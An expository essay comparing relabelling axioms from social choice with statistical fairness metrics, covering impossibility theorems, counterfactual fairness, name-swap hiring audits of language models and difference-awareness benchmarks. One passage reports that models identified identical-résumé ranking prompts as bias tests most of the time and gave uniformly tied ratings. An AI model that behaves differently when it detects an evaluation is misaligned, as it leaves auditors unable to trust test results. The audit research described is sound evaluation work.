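A model can give two people equal weight and still allocate unequally between them. Suppose it has ten tasks to give out, and one recipient produces 3 units per task while the other produces 1. Giving all the tasks to the first produces 30 units, compared with 20 for an even split. A model that maximises the total therefore gives the second recipient nothing, even though it counts a unit from either recipient equally. To find out whether the model favours a particular person, the tester has to swap the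 two recipients' names and check whether the tasks go to the person now listed as producing 3 units.

Other researchers infer weights from hypothetical choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. They reported that GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that more capable models made more coherent choices, which supports taking such utilities seriously.

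An exchange rate is not a direct observation, though, and it can be extreme even when the preference behind it is weak. The researchers modelled the utility of saving N people from a group as a·ln N + b. If a is the same for two groups, the exchange rate between them is

exp((b₁ − b₂)/a).

Suppose a model picks the first group 59% of the time when both groups are the same size. If the noise in its choices has a standard deviation of 1, this corresponds to a utility difference of about 0.23. The exchange rate is then about 1.3 to 1 if a, the model's sensitivity to the number of lives, is 1, but 10 to 1 if a is 0.1. A model whose choices barely depend on the number of lives can therefore seem to value some people ten times as much as others.

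The method also assumes that one set of utilities lies behind all the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes this. Across models and subjects, it finds cycles in the pairwise choices that no single ordering can explain, and a mixture of several orderings often predicts new choices better. The paper compares a model to a parliament. If that is right, an exchange rate reflects the combined effect of several orderings, and none of them need contain the weights it implies. The results of Shi and colleagues raise a related doubt, since weights that change under mild persuasion are weak evidence of what a model would do in another context.

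Country names also carry information. Life expectancy is higher in Japan than in the US, so a model that counts every year of life equally could still choose to save the Japanese person. A test can avoid most of these problems by describing two patients with the same age, illness and expected years of life, and swapping only their nationalities. If the model's choice follows the nationality across many such pairs, with each nationality listed first equally often, the model is giving weight to nationality itself, at least in that kind of question.

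## How the axioms differ from statistical fairness metrics

Swapping two patients' nationalities can show that nationality affects a model's choice, but not how many patients of each nationality the model would treat in a real hospital. Measuring that requires a statistical fairness metric, which compares rates between groups. Much of the research on fairness in machine learning uses such metrics. A model can pass a relabelling test and fail a statistical metric, or the reverse.

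### Three group metrics

Suppose that 100 people from group G and 100 from group H apply for jobs at a large company. A model reads each application and estimates the chance that the applicant would do the job well. The form states the applicant's group, but the score doesn't depend on it. The table gives the number of applicants with each score and, in brackets, how many of them would really do well:

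| Score | Group G | Group H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 45 (36) | 20 (16) |
| 60% | 15 (9) | 10 (6) |
| 40% | 20 (8) | 15 (6) |
| 20% | 20 (4) | 55 (11) |
| All | 100 (57) | 100 (39) |

The company hires everyone with a score above 50%. For each applicant, A is their group, S is their score, D is the decision (1 for a job offer, 0 for a rejection), and Y is whether they would do well (1 if so, 0 if not).

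Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = G) = P(D = 1 | A = H).

The company hires 60 people from G and 30 from H, so the rates are 60% and 30%, and the condition fails.

Equalized odds requires equal selection rates among the people who would do well, and also among those who would not:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = G) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = H), for y = 1 and y = 0.

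Both parts of the condition fail. Among applicants who would do well, 45 out of 57 in G get a job (79%), compared with 22 out of 39 in H (56%). Among those who would not, 15 out of 43 in G get one (35%), compared with 8 out of 61 in H (13%).

Calibration within groups requires a score to mean what it appears to mean in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and each group a.

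This condition holds. For example, 36 of the 45 people in G with a score of 80% would do well, and so would 16 of the 20 in H.

Calibration differs from predictive parity, which requires the people hired from each group to be equally likely to do well. Here, 75% of the people hired from G do well, compared with 73% of those hired from H. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity because the scores above the cut-off may be spread differently in the two groups.

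*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which either holds or doesn't, from a metric, which measures how far a system is from meeting the criterion. Demographic parity fails in this example, and the corresponding metric is a difference of 30 percentage points, or a ratio of one half.

### Rates and relabelled copies

The equation that defines neutrality contains no probabilities, so whether a rule satisfies it doesn't depend on how people actually vote. The probabilities in the three formulas above depend on the particular population of applicants. If next year's applicants from G and H have the same distribution of scores, the same model with the same cut-off will achieve demographic parity, even if it doesn't this year.

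One pair of runs is enough to refute neutrality, but demographic parity compares selection rates across groups, so no single decision can refute it. Unlike violations of an axiom, errors can also cancel out in a metric. If a model unfairly rejects ten people from G and unfairly hires ten others from G, its selection rate for G is the same as if it had made none of these errors.

The contrast is less sharp when a tester reports a satisfaction degree, which depends on the distribution of profiles. But each profile still contributes a comparison of the model with itself, whereas comparing selection rates means comparing different people, who may differ in much more than their group.

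The tests also need different information:

| Test | Group of each person | True outcomes | Representative sample | Running the model on altered inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity, neutrality | no | no | only to estimate how common violations are | yes |
| Demographic parity | yes | no | yes | no |
| Equalized odds, calibration | yes | yes | yes | no |

An auditor who has only last year's hiring records can compute selection rates but can't run a relabelling test. An auditor who can only query the model is in the opposite position. The standard fairness toolkits suit the first auditor better. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), they assume labelled data from a real population and don't natively support pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute.

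True outcomes are often the hardest to get. The company learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, so it would not know most of the bracketed numbers in the lower half of the table. Records can also be misleading. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that uses arrest records to predict crime. A person with no arrests may have broken the law in a neighbourhood with few police.

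### Passing one kind of test and failing the other

The company's single cut-off passes the relabelling test. If any applicant's form listed H instead of G, the score and the decision would be the same. The selection rates still differ, at 60% for G and 30% for H, because the applicants from G have higher scores.

Now suppose the company uses separate cut-offs. It hires applicants from G only if they score 80%, and applicants from H if they score at least 40%. That gives 45 people from each group, so demographic parity holds. But the 35 applicants from G who scored 60% or 40% would have been hired if their forms had listed H, and the 25 from H with the same scores would have been rejected if their forms had listed G. Swapping the label changes 60 of the 200 decisions.

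Separate cut-offs don't produce equalized odds either. Among people who would do well, the selection rate is now 63% for G and 72% for H, so the gap has reversed. The company also hires 64 good employees out of 90, down from 67.

Which rule is better depends partly on what the scores measure. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities that matter for a decision, such as knowledge of the job, from observable features, such as years of experience. Assuming that the features reflect the qualities accurately supports a single cut-off. Correcting for the group is supported by a different assumption, that the groups are equal in the qualities and any difference in the features comes from how society produced or measured them. In the example, it is given that the scores are accurate and the groups differ. A real company has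 to argue for one assumption or the other, because neither the relabelling test nor the selection rates can show which is right.

As a second example, suppose that 60 voters from group G and 40 from group H vote on ten yes-or-no issues, and the groups disagree on all ten. Majority rule gives G every decision. Any other anonymous and neutral rule that decides each issue separately and always picks a winner does the same, unless it is a perverse rule that gives every decision to H. This is because anonymity means the result can depend only on the 60–40 split, and neutrality means it can't depend on which answer has 60 votes.

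To apply a metric, we must first decide what counts as a good outcome for a voter. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2021) observes that fairness definitions in machine learning usually assume everyone wants the same result, such as a loan, whereas social choice theory allows people to want different things. A natural substitute for a shared goal is the share of issues on which a voter gets their way. Under majority rule, that share is 100% for G and 0% for H, although every ballot counts equally.

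Suppose instead that one voter from G decides six of the issues alone and one voter from H decides the other four. The results are now proportional to the sizes of the groups, but the rule violates anonymity as badly as any rule could, because 98 people have no influence. If the voter from G traded ballots with someone from H, six results would change. (Proportional results are not the same as parity. Equal success rates would require five issues each.)

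A system can still pass both kinds of test. Drawing a random voter to decide each issue treats all voters equally and gives H four issues out of ten on average. In the hiring example, a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of a job would satisfy both neutrality and demographic parity.

It would also hire many people who can't do the job, which neither condition forbids. Baumann raises a similar problem for group criteria, called "levelling down". The company could achieve parity by hiring only 30 people from G, which would help nobody in H.

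### Individual fairness

Some definitions of fairness share features with both kinds of test. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They allow random decisions, so a classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution Mx over outcomes. The classifier is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

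D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The number d(x, y), from 0 to 1, measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how different their distributions are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes.

Like an axiom, this condition covers every pair of individuals and contains no rates. The relabelling test for a group label is a special case, in which d is 0 for any two applications that differ only in the label and 1 for all other pairs. The condition then requires that applications differing only in the label have the same chance of success, and nothing else.

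A finer measure of similarity asks for more. Let d be the difference between two applicants' scores. The company's single cut-off now fails, because applicants with scores of 60% and 40% are only 0.2 apart, yet one certainly gets a job and the other certainly doesn't. Any deterministic cut-off has this problem, so Dwork and colleagues need randomness. If the company hired each applicant with a probability equal to the score, it would be individually fair. (Their own method searches for the fair classifier that costs the company least, which is a linear programming problem.)

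On average, this lottery hires 57 people from G and 39 from H, so the selection rates still differ by 18 percentage points. With this d, no individually fair rule can have a larger gap. If we rank each group by score and pair applicants of equal rank, the scores within a pair differ by 18 points on average. Under an individually fair rule, the two people's chances of a job can't differ by more than their scores do.

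Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. It uses the Earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance over all ways of matching one group with the other. Individual fairness guarantees approximate demographic parity if and only if this distance is small.

They also show why parity alone is not enough. A company that wanted the members of one group to fail could satisfy parity by selecting from both groups at the same rate, while deliberately choosing people from that group who were likely to fail.

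Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object that individual fairness is empty until someone defines similarity, which already requires a view of what is fair. Dwork and colleagues accept that obtaining a similarity measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. The relabelling test requires less, because people can more easily agree that two applications are identical apart from a label than that they are 0.2 apart. People still have to agree on which labels to ignore.

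### Counterfactual fairness

Swapping a label leaves everything else on the form unchanged. But if an applicant had really belonged to another group, other things might have been different too, such as their school, their neighbourhood or their job history. Kusner and colleagues build this into their definition. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group a, and for any other group a′,

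P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a), for every y.

The notation A←a′ means that we set the person's group to a′ and update every feature that the group influences. To do this, we first infer the person's background characteristics from what we know about them, then change the group and recalculate those features. This requires a causal model of what influences what.

In one of their examples, a car insurer can't observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars more, but don't drive any differently. Let U be aggressiveness, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that a person's taste for red cars is X = U + A.

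Suppose two people have the same aggressiveness, U = 1, but X is 2 for the group member and 1 for the other person. An insurer that sets its price in proportion to X charges the group member twice as much, although both are equally likely to have an accident. The insurer still passes the relabelling test because its formula doesn't use group membership.

An insurer that sets its price according to X − A charges both people the same and is counterfactually fair, but it fails the relabelling test. If someone changes only the group on the member's form and not the red car, X − A rises from 1 to 2. Kusner and colleagues conclude more generally that leaving out a protected attribute can create unfairness.

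Counterfactual fairness also differs from demographic parity. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, showed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that neither condition implies the other. Rosenblatt and Witter had argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that the two are equivalent.

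The company's separate cut-offs help to explain one half of Silva's argument. They select the top 45% of each group, so they achieve parity, but they are counterfactually fair only if everyone in the top 45% of their own group would also have been in the top 45% of the other group, had they belonged to it. Silva's counterexample standardises scores within each group, and whether the result is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's score and the score they would have had in the other group. No experiment can measure this correlation, because nobody belongs to both groups.

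A counterfactually fair model can select groups at different rates, because it may use anything that group membership doesn't cause, even if it is more common in one group. This can't happen if nothing outside the model connects group membership with the other variables. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, under this assumption, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for a well-known case of university admissions.

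That case also illustrates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total disappears or reverses within each part. Suppose one department admits 80% of its applicants and another admits 20%, whatever their sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 68 men and 32 women. Both departments pass the relabelling test, but the university fails demographic parity. Whether its admissions are counterfactually fair depends on whether sex influences where people apply. Some versions of counterfactual fairness let the analyst declare a particular influence acceptable.

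### Name-swap audits

In a name-swap audit, researchers submit the same application under different names and compare the decisions. Economists have long done this with human employers. The audit is a relabelling test, but researchers usually report the results as a difference between groups, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The applications in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model saw one application at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview.

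Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White name got a yes, c the number in which only the Black name did, and N the number of all pairs. Then

gap between groups = (b − c)/N, and share of decisions that changed = (b + c)/N.

The gap is close to a demographic parity metric, and the share of changed decisions measures failures of the relabelling test. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a similar quantity, the Unfairness Score, which is the fraction of people whose result would change if their group did. For five of the models, the counts that Gao and colleagues report give:

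| Model | Release | Gap in favour of White names (percentage points) | Decisions that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini shows no significant racial gap, but its decision changed in 1,775 pairs, favouring the White name in 871 and the Black name in 904. Gemma-4-31B has a significant gap in favour of Black names, but its decisions changed far less often. An employer would therefore prefer GPT-5.4-mini if it ranked the two models by the gap, but Gemma-4-31B if it ranked them by consistency.

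Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race. A name's other associations may affect the answer, or answers may vary between runs. Repeating some prompts and swapping names within each race would separate these causes.

The direction of the gap depends on the model's age. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names and men. None of the newer models significantly favoured White names, and most of them showed a significant preference for Black names and women, usually by a small margin.

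Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less when they tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. A candidate's position in a list mattered about as much as any racial difference, or more. These comparisons are also averages, so they don't measure how many individual decisions would change if the name changed.

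The study also shows a weakness in testing with identical content. When the models ranked four copies of the same application under names from different racial groups, they rated the copies as tied every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A perfect score on such a test doesn't show how a model treats names when the applications really differ.

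Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, with each racial group appearing equally often at each quality level and position. This is more realistic, but the evidence comes from averages over many lists, as with a group metric. Gao and colleagues showed each version of an application in a separate prompt, which keeps the exact comparison without placing identical applications side by side.

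Another problem is that many audits change more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version in two roles, regular recruiter and senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average.

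The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. The researchers therefore ran another experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models, varying the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

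This may help explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. GPT-4o-mini invited women to interviews more often than men in the study by Gao and colleagues, but gave men higher salaries in the study by Keita and colleagues. The studies asked the model different questions and changed different things on the résumé.

Swapping names can't show whether a model reacts to other signs of a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that résumés without names still reveal their writers' backgrounds. *Beyond the Name* (2026) has a suitable design for studying such signs. It uses 620 versions of 20 résumés that differ only in the additional information section, which contains obvious or subtle hints of a particular background. The stated language skills are always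 the same, because earlier work had identified them as the main giveaway.

### Two kinds of impossibility theorem

The metrics can conflict with one another, as the axioms can, but for different reasons. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions on a score that estimates the chance of some outcome. One is calibration within groups. The other two are balance conditions, similar to equalized odds but for scores instead of decisions. The average score must be the same in both groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. The paper proves that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups (equal base rates).

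The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members with the outcome, and y the average score of those without it. Calibration makes the average score in the group equal to p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which is the same as

(1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the hiring example, the base rates are 57% and 39%. People who would do well have an average score of 67% in G and 54% in H, so balance fails.

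Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies even when the scoring rule has no access to anyone's group, so a rule that passes a relabelling test is still subject to this limit.

Chouldechova found a related conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates. For any group,

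FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who have the outcome. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who get the label, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who don't get it. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the label is never wrong.

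This explains much of a public dispute about COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's maker replied that it satisfied predictive parity. In data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county, official records showed that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. At those rates, if PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, the formula gives an FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Both sides' figures could therefore be correct even though they disagreed about which ones matter.

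These conflicts between fairness metrics depend on the population, and they disappear if the base rates become equal. Moulin's theorem about resolute rules depends only on the numbers of voters and alternatives, so it holds whatever the voters prefer.

The same is true of Arrow's theorem, which concerns functions that turn a profile into a collective ranking of all the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions: the function must handle every possible profile, it must respect unanimous preferences, no single voter may always get their way, and the collective ranking of any two alternatives must depend only on how the voters rank those two. With at least two voters and three alternatives, no function meets all four.

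The choir's election shows how hard the last condition is to meet. One way to try is to rank the cities by head-to-head majorities, but these form a cycle. Borda does give a ranking, with Bologna ahead of Antwerp by 8 points to 7. But if members 4 and 5 move Cork from second place to last, Antwerp leads Bologna by 9 points to 8, although nobody has changed their mind about those two cities.

Neutrality is not among Arrow's conditions, and anonymity is relevant only because it rules out a dictator. A rule that always follows one fixed voter's ranking satisfies neutrality and all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite a 2023 paper by Mishra as using Arrow's theorem to prove that no AI system can treat all its users and supervisors equally. As stated, that conclusion is too strong, because the Borda rule treats all voters equally. Arrow's theorem rules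 out combining equal treatment with his other conditions.

A theorem that holds for all data may still matter less in practice. Moulin's conflict rarely comes up in large electorates. Arrow's conflict disappears if voters' preferences are known to follow certain patterns. For example, if an odd number of voters all prefer alternatives closer to their own position on a left–right line, majority comparisons always produce a ranking. The conflict between calibration and balance can disappear too, but different base rates and imperfect predictions are both common.

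### Are "bias" and "fairness" good names?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou propose calling failures of anonymity "bias" and link neutrality to "fairness", but both words already have other meanings in machine learning. Poe and El Mestari point out that "bias" traditionally means a deviation from a true value, whereas fairness research uses it for a deviation from similarity between groups. They argue that switching between these meanings leads people to reject accurate predictions as errors.

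A violation of anonymity differs from both because it requires neither a true value nor groups. There may be no correct city for the choir to visit, for example. "Bias" is still a reasonable word for the violation when it has a direction, as when a rule counts one member's ballot twice. GPT-5.4-mini's hiring decisions changed with the name about equally often in either direction, so "arbitrary" would be more accurate for them. An applicant who lost an interview because of a name would still have reason to complain, even though neither group came out ahead.

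The word "bias" is more likely to mislead readers when a model passes than when it fails. The insurer that charges more for red cars would count as "unbiased" in the proposed sense, though many people would reasonably call it biased. A statement that the decisions didn't change when the testers swapped the group labels is harder to misread.

"Fairness" is a worse name for neutrality. If the choir breaks ties alphabetically, it treats Bologna unequally, but a city has no claim to a concert. When the alternatives are people, such as job applicants, neutrality captures the part of fairness that says nobody should lose out because of a label, but it doesn't cover what people end up with. Finocchiaro and colleagues explain that fairness in social choice theory often means that everyone gets what they consider at least an equal share, or that nobody would prefer someone else's share, and neutrality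 doesn't guarantee either.

Poe and El Mestari go further and claim that fair machine learning has only one conception of fairness, which is similar outcomes for different groups. That conception leaves out the applicant who wants assurance that the name on the form made no difference. If either axiom deserves to be called fairness, anonymity deserves it more, because voters are usually people and have an interest in counting equally.

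## Choosing which labels may be swapped

Before running a relabelling test, a tester has to decide which differences between people are irrelevant. A tester who swaps the names on two ballots assumes that names don't matter, and one who swaps the nationalities of two patients assumes the same about nationality. The tester can state these assumptions exactly by specifying which swaps are permitted.

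A test of full anonymity permits every permutation of the voters. If a test permits only the permutation that leaves every voter in place, every rule passes, even "member 1 decides". Weaker versions of anonymity fall between these two, and most allow swaps only within a group, district or role.

### Two districts

Suppose two districts, Hill and Valley, vote on whether a new road should follow route *a* or route *b*. Hill has three voters and Valley has seven. Both routes run through Hill, so the districts have agreed that each vote from Hill counts double. The votes add up to 13 points, and a route needs 7 to win.

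| | Hill (2 points each) | Valley (1 point each) | Points for *a* | Points for *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ballots | *a*, *a*, *b* | two *a*, five *b* | 6 | 7 |
| After one swap between districts | *a*, *a*, *a* | one *a*, six *b* | 7 | 6 |

Trading ballots within a district never changes the points. But if the supporter of *b* in Hill trades ballots with a supporter of *a* in Valley, the winner changes from *b* to *a*, even though four people still want *a* and six still want *b*.

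On 672 of the 1,024 possible profiles, the result depends on which district each route's supporters live in. A tester who tries every permutation will therefore score the rule at 34% on full anonymity and 100% on anonymity within districts. The 34% is a defect unless living next to the road is a good reason for extra weight, and no test can settle whether it is.

The weaker test doesn't check the size of the weight. The rule would still pass if Hill votes counted fifty times or not at all. But once the districts have agreed on double weight for Hill, the tester can check it by replacing one Hill ballot with two Valley ballots marked the same way. Under the agreed rule, this never changes the result.

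### Groups and roles

*Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) uses the term group-wise anonymity for treating voters within each group alike. Because this condition doesn't cover fairness between groups, the paper adds separate guarantees of what each group is entitled to.

Sometimes a swap between groups isn't possible. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) considers two types of voter. Some have a favourite point on a line and like other points less the further they are from it, while others have a least favourite point and prefer to be far from it. The model fixes each voter's type in advance. A swap between types would give both voters preferences that the model rules out for them, so the paper permits swaps only among voters of the same type.

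A rule can also treat people differently according to their roles. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of a university hiring committee in which the chair decides alone, and the committee votes only if the chair is indifferent. Ordinary members can trade ballots without changing the result, but a trade between the chair and a member could change it. The university can write this rule before anyone knows who will be chair.

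All these conditions become full anonymity if the relevant feature is part of the ballot. Let voter i submit the pair (Pᵢ, xᵢ), where xᵢ is a feature such as "Hill" or "chair". Two voters can then exchange their pairs without changing the result, and their names are the only labels. People who disagree about whether a rule treats voters equally are often disagreeing about what belongs in xᵢ.

### Reasons to restrict the swaps

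One reason is that a decision can affect some people more than others. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, anonymity rules out all weighted voting, including giving countries votes in proportion to their populations. But weighting by population treats citizens more equally. Giving Germany and Malta one vote each treats the two countries equally but gives each Maltese citizen far more influence than each German.

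Bartholdi and colleagues mention an alternative to proportional weights, Penrose's 1946 proposal to weight each representative by the square root of the population. If citizens vote independently and at random, the chance that a given citizen decides the result in a country of N people is proportional to 1/√N. Each citizen of a country four times as large is therefore half as likely to be decisive, and doubling the representative's weight compensates. Real citizens don't vote at random, so the argument is only a rough guide.

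Another reason is that the same people may lose every time, like the 40% minority that majority rule outvoted on all ten issues. Similarly, Bachmann and colleagues describe how their study-advice chatbot might repeatedly leave out a university that offers suitable courses, even if each answer is defensible by itself. A test that examines one answer at a time would miss this pattern.

A third reason, which applies to the content of an answer, is that some questions are about facts specific to a group, and a model that ignores the group gets them wrong.

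### Difference awareness in language models

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) define "difference awareness" as a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should, as in a question about the US military draft, which has applied to men but not to women. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating all groups the same.

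Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The possible answers are one group, another group, or no difference. The right answer is one of the groups in half of the questions and "no difference" in the other half. Four sets are descriptive and test factual knowledge. One question concerns a shop that bans headwear, and answering it correctly requires knowing that US law treats a hijab differently from a baseball cap. The other four sets are normative and depend on values. One question asks who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize.

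Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks a group, out of the 1,000 where it should. Let W be the number on which it wrongly picks a group, out of the 1,000 where it should not. The two scores are

difference awareness = A/1,000, and contextual awareness = A/(A + W).

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0% on difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 100% on difference awareness and 50% on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

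Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on two established fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 75% on the new measures of difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness, but not on difference awareness.

Telling three of the larger models to avoid bias made their difference awareness worse in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to recognise group differences improved difference awareness on the normative questions, but contextual awareness generally fell because the models also picked a group when they shouldn't have.

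Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, ran the four normative sets on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They therefore split the task into two steps. The model first decided whether group membership was relevant and then answered the question. For GPT-5.6 Luna, difference awareness was as follows, in percent:

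| Question set | Asked once | Asked to answer again | Two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 0.8 | 41.9 |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1 | 12.0 | 43.6 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 24.8 | 89.7 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 11.6 | 55.8 |

The middle column averages three prompts, two of which told the model to avoid bias while the other only repeated the question.

On affirmative action, the two-step method mostly replaced one default with another, although it looks best in the table. In the first step, GPT-5.6 Luna judged group membership relevant in 97% of the questions, when it was relevant in only half. Its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, and it answered correctly in only about 14% of the cases that called for equal treatment. Accuracy rose to 86% when the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step, so the model's main difficulty on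 these questions was judging whether group membership was relevant.

Training can help too. *DART* (2026) raised a small Llama model's accuracy on such questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. As its accuracy improved, the model's explanations for its answers became more harmful, and a further stage of training had to correct this.

A low score on the normative sets may also reflect a disagreement about values, so a low score on the descriptive sets is stronger evidence of a defect. For affirmative action, the benchmark counts extra support for a group as correct if a job pays more than 1.25 times the median US wage and the group's share of that job is less than three quarters of its share of the workforce. A model that rejected all affirmative action would score zero on difference awareness, even if it could state all the relevant statistics correctly. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold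 other values, and advise them to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

### What an exception has to justify

Wang and colleagues also warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make differences between groups seem fixed and legitimate. Every exception removes permutations from the test, so whoever chooses the exceptions also decides which biases the test can't detect.

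The road vote shows how someone could exploit this. Suppose an official redraws the boundary to put Hill's supporter of *b* in Valley and one of Valley's supporters of *a* in Hill. This has the same effect as the swap in the table, so *a* wins. The rule still scores 100% on anonymity within districts, because that test doesn't check how the boundary was drawn. Under the county rule described earlier, slightly more than a quarter of the voters can win if there are many large counties and those voters live in the right places.

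One safeguard is to attach exceptions to roles rather than named people. Bartholdi and colleagues observe that laws written with particular individuals in mind have often not been benevolent. A tester can check for this by swapping two people along with their roles. If Alex is the chair and Bailey is a member, swapping both their roles and their ballots should not change the result. But a law that denied the vote to everyone of one race would also pass this check, so the feature an exception is based on also needs a justification.

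Bachmann and colleagues want stakeholders' weights to be set democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. The council needs its own voting rule, which can't use weights that nobody has agreed on yet. Equal votes are the natural starting point, which is a good reason to treat full anonymity as the default and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

### Fairness between groups

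If the concern is a lasting minority, one option is to let the voting rule see who belongs to which group. Mohsin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Design Fair and Private Voting Rules*, measure how unequally an alternative *a* benefits two groups by its imbalance,

|W₁(a) − W₂(a)| / W(a),

where W₁ and W₂ are the average benefits to the two groups and W is the average over all voters. The imbalance counts as zero if W(a) is zero.

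In their example, 80 voters belong to the majority and 20 to the minority. Each voter gets 2 points of benefit if their first choice wins, 1 if their second choice wins, and 0 if their last choice wins:

| Winner | Average for the majority | Average for the minority | Average for all | Imbalance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.625 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

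Borda elects A, which every minority voter ranks last. Minimizing imbalance elects B, which lowers the average benefit by about 8%. C has the highest imbalance because it favors the minority over a much larger group.

Mohsin and colleagues consider only alternatives whose average benefit is at least a fraction α of the highest possible. Without this limit, minimising imbalance could select an alternative that everyone ranks last, because its imbalance is zero. The choice of α makes the trade-off between fairness and efficiency explicit. In the example, B wins if α is at most 0.92, and A wins if α is higher.

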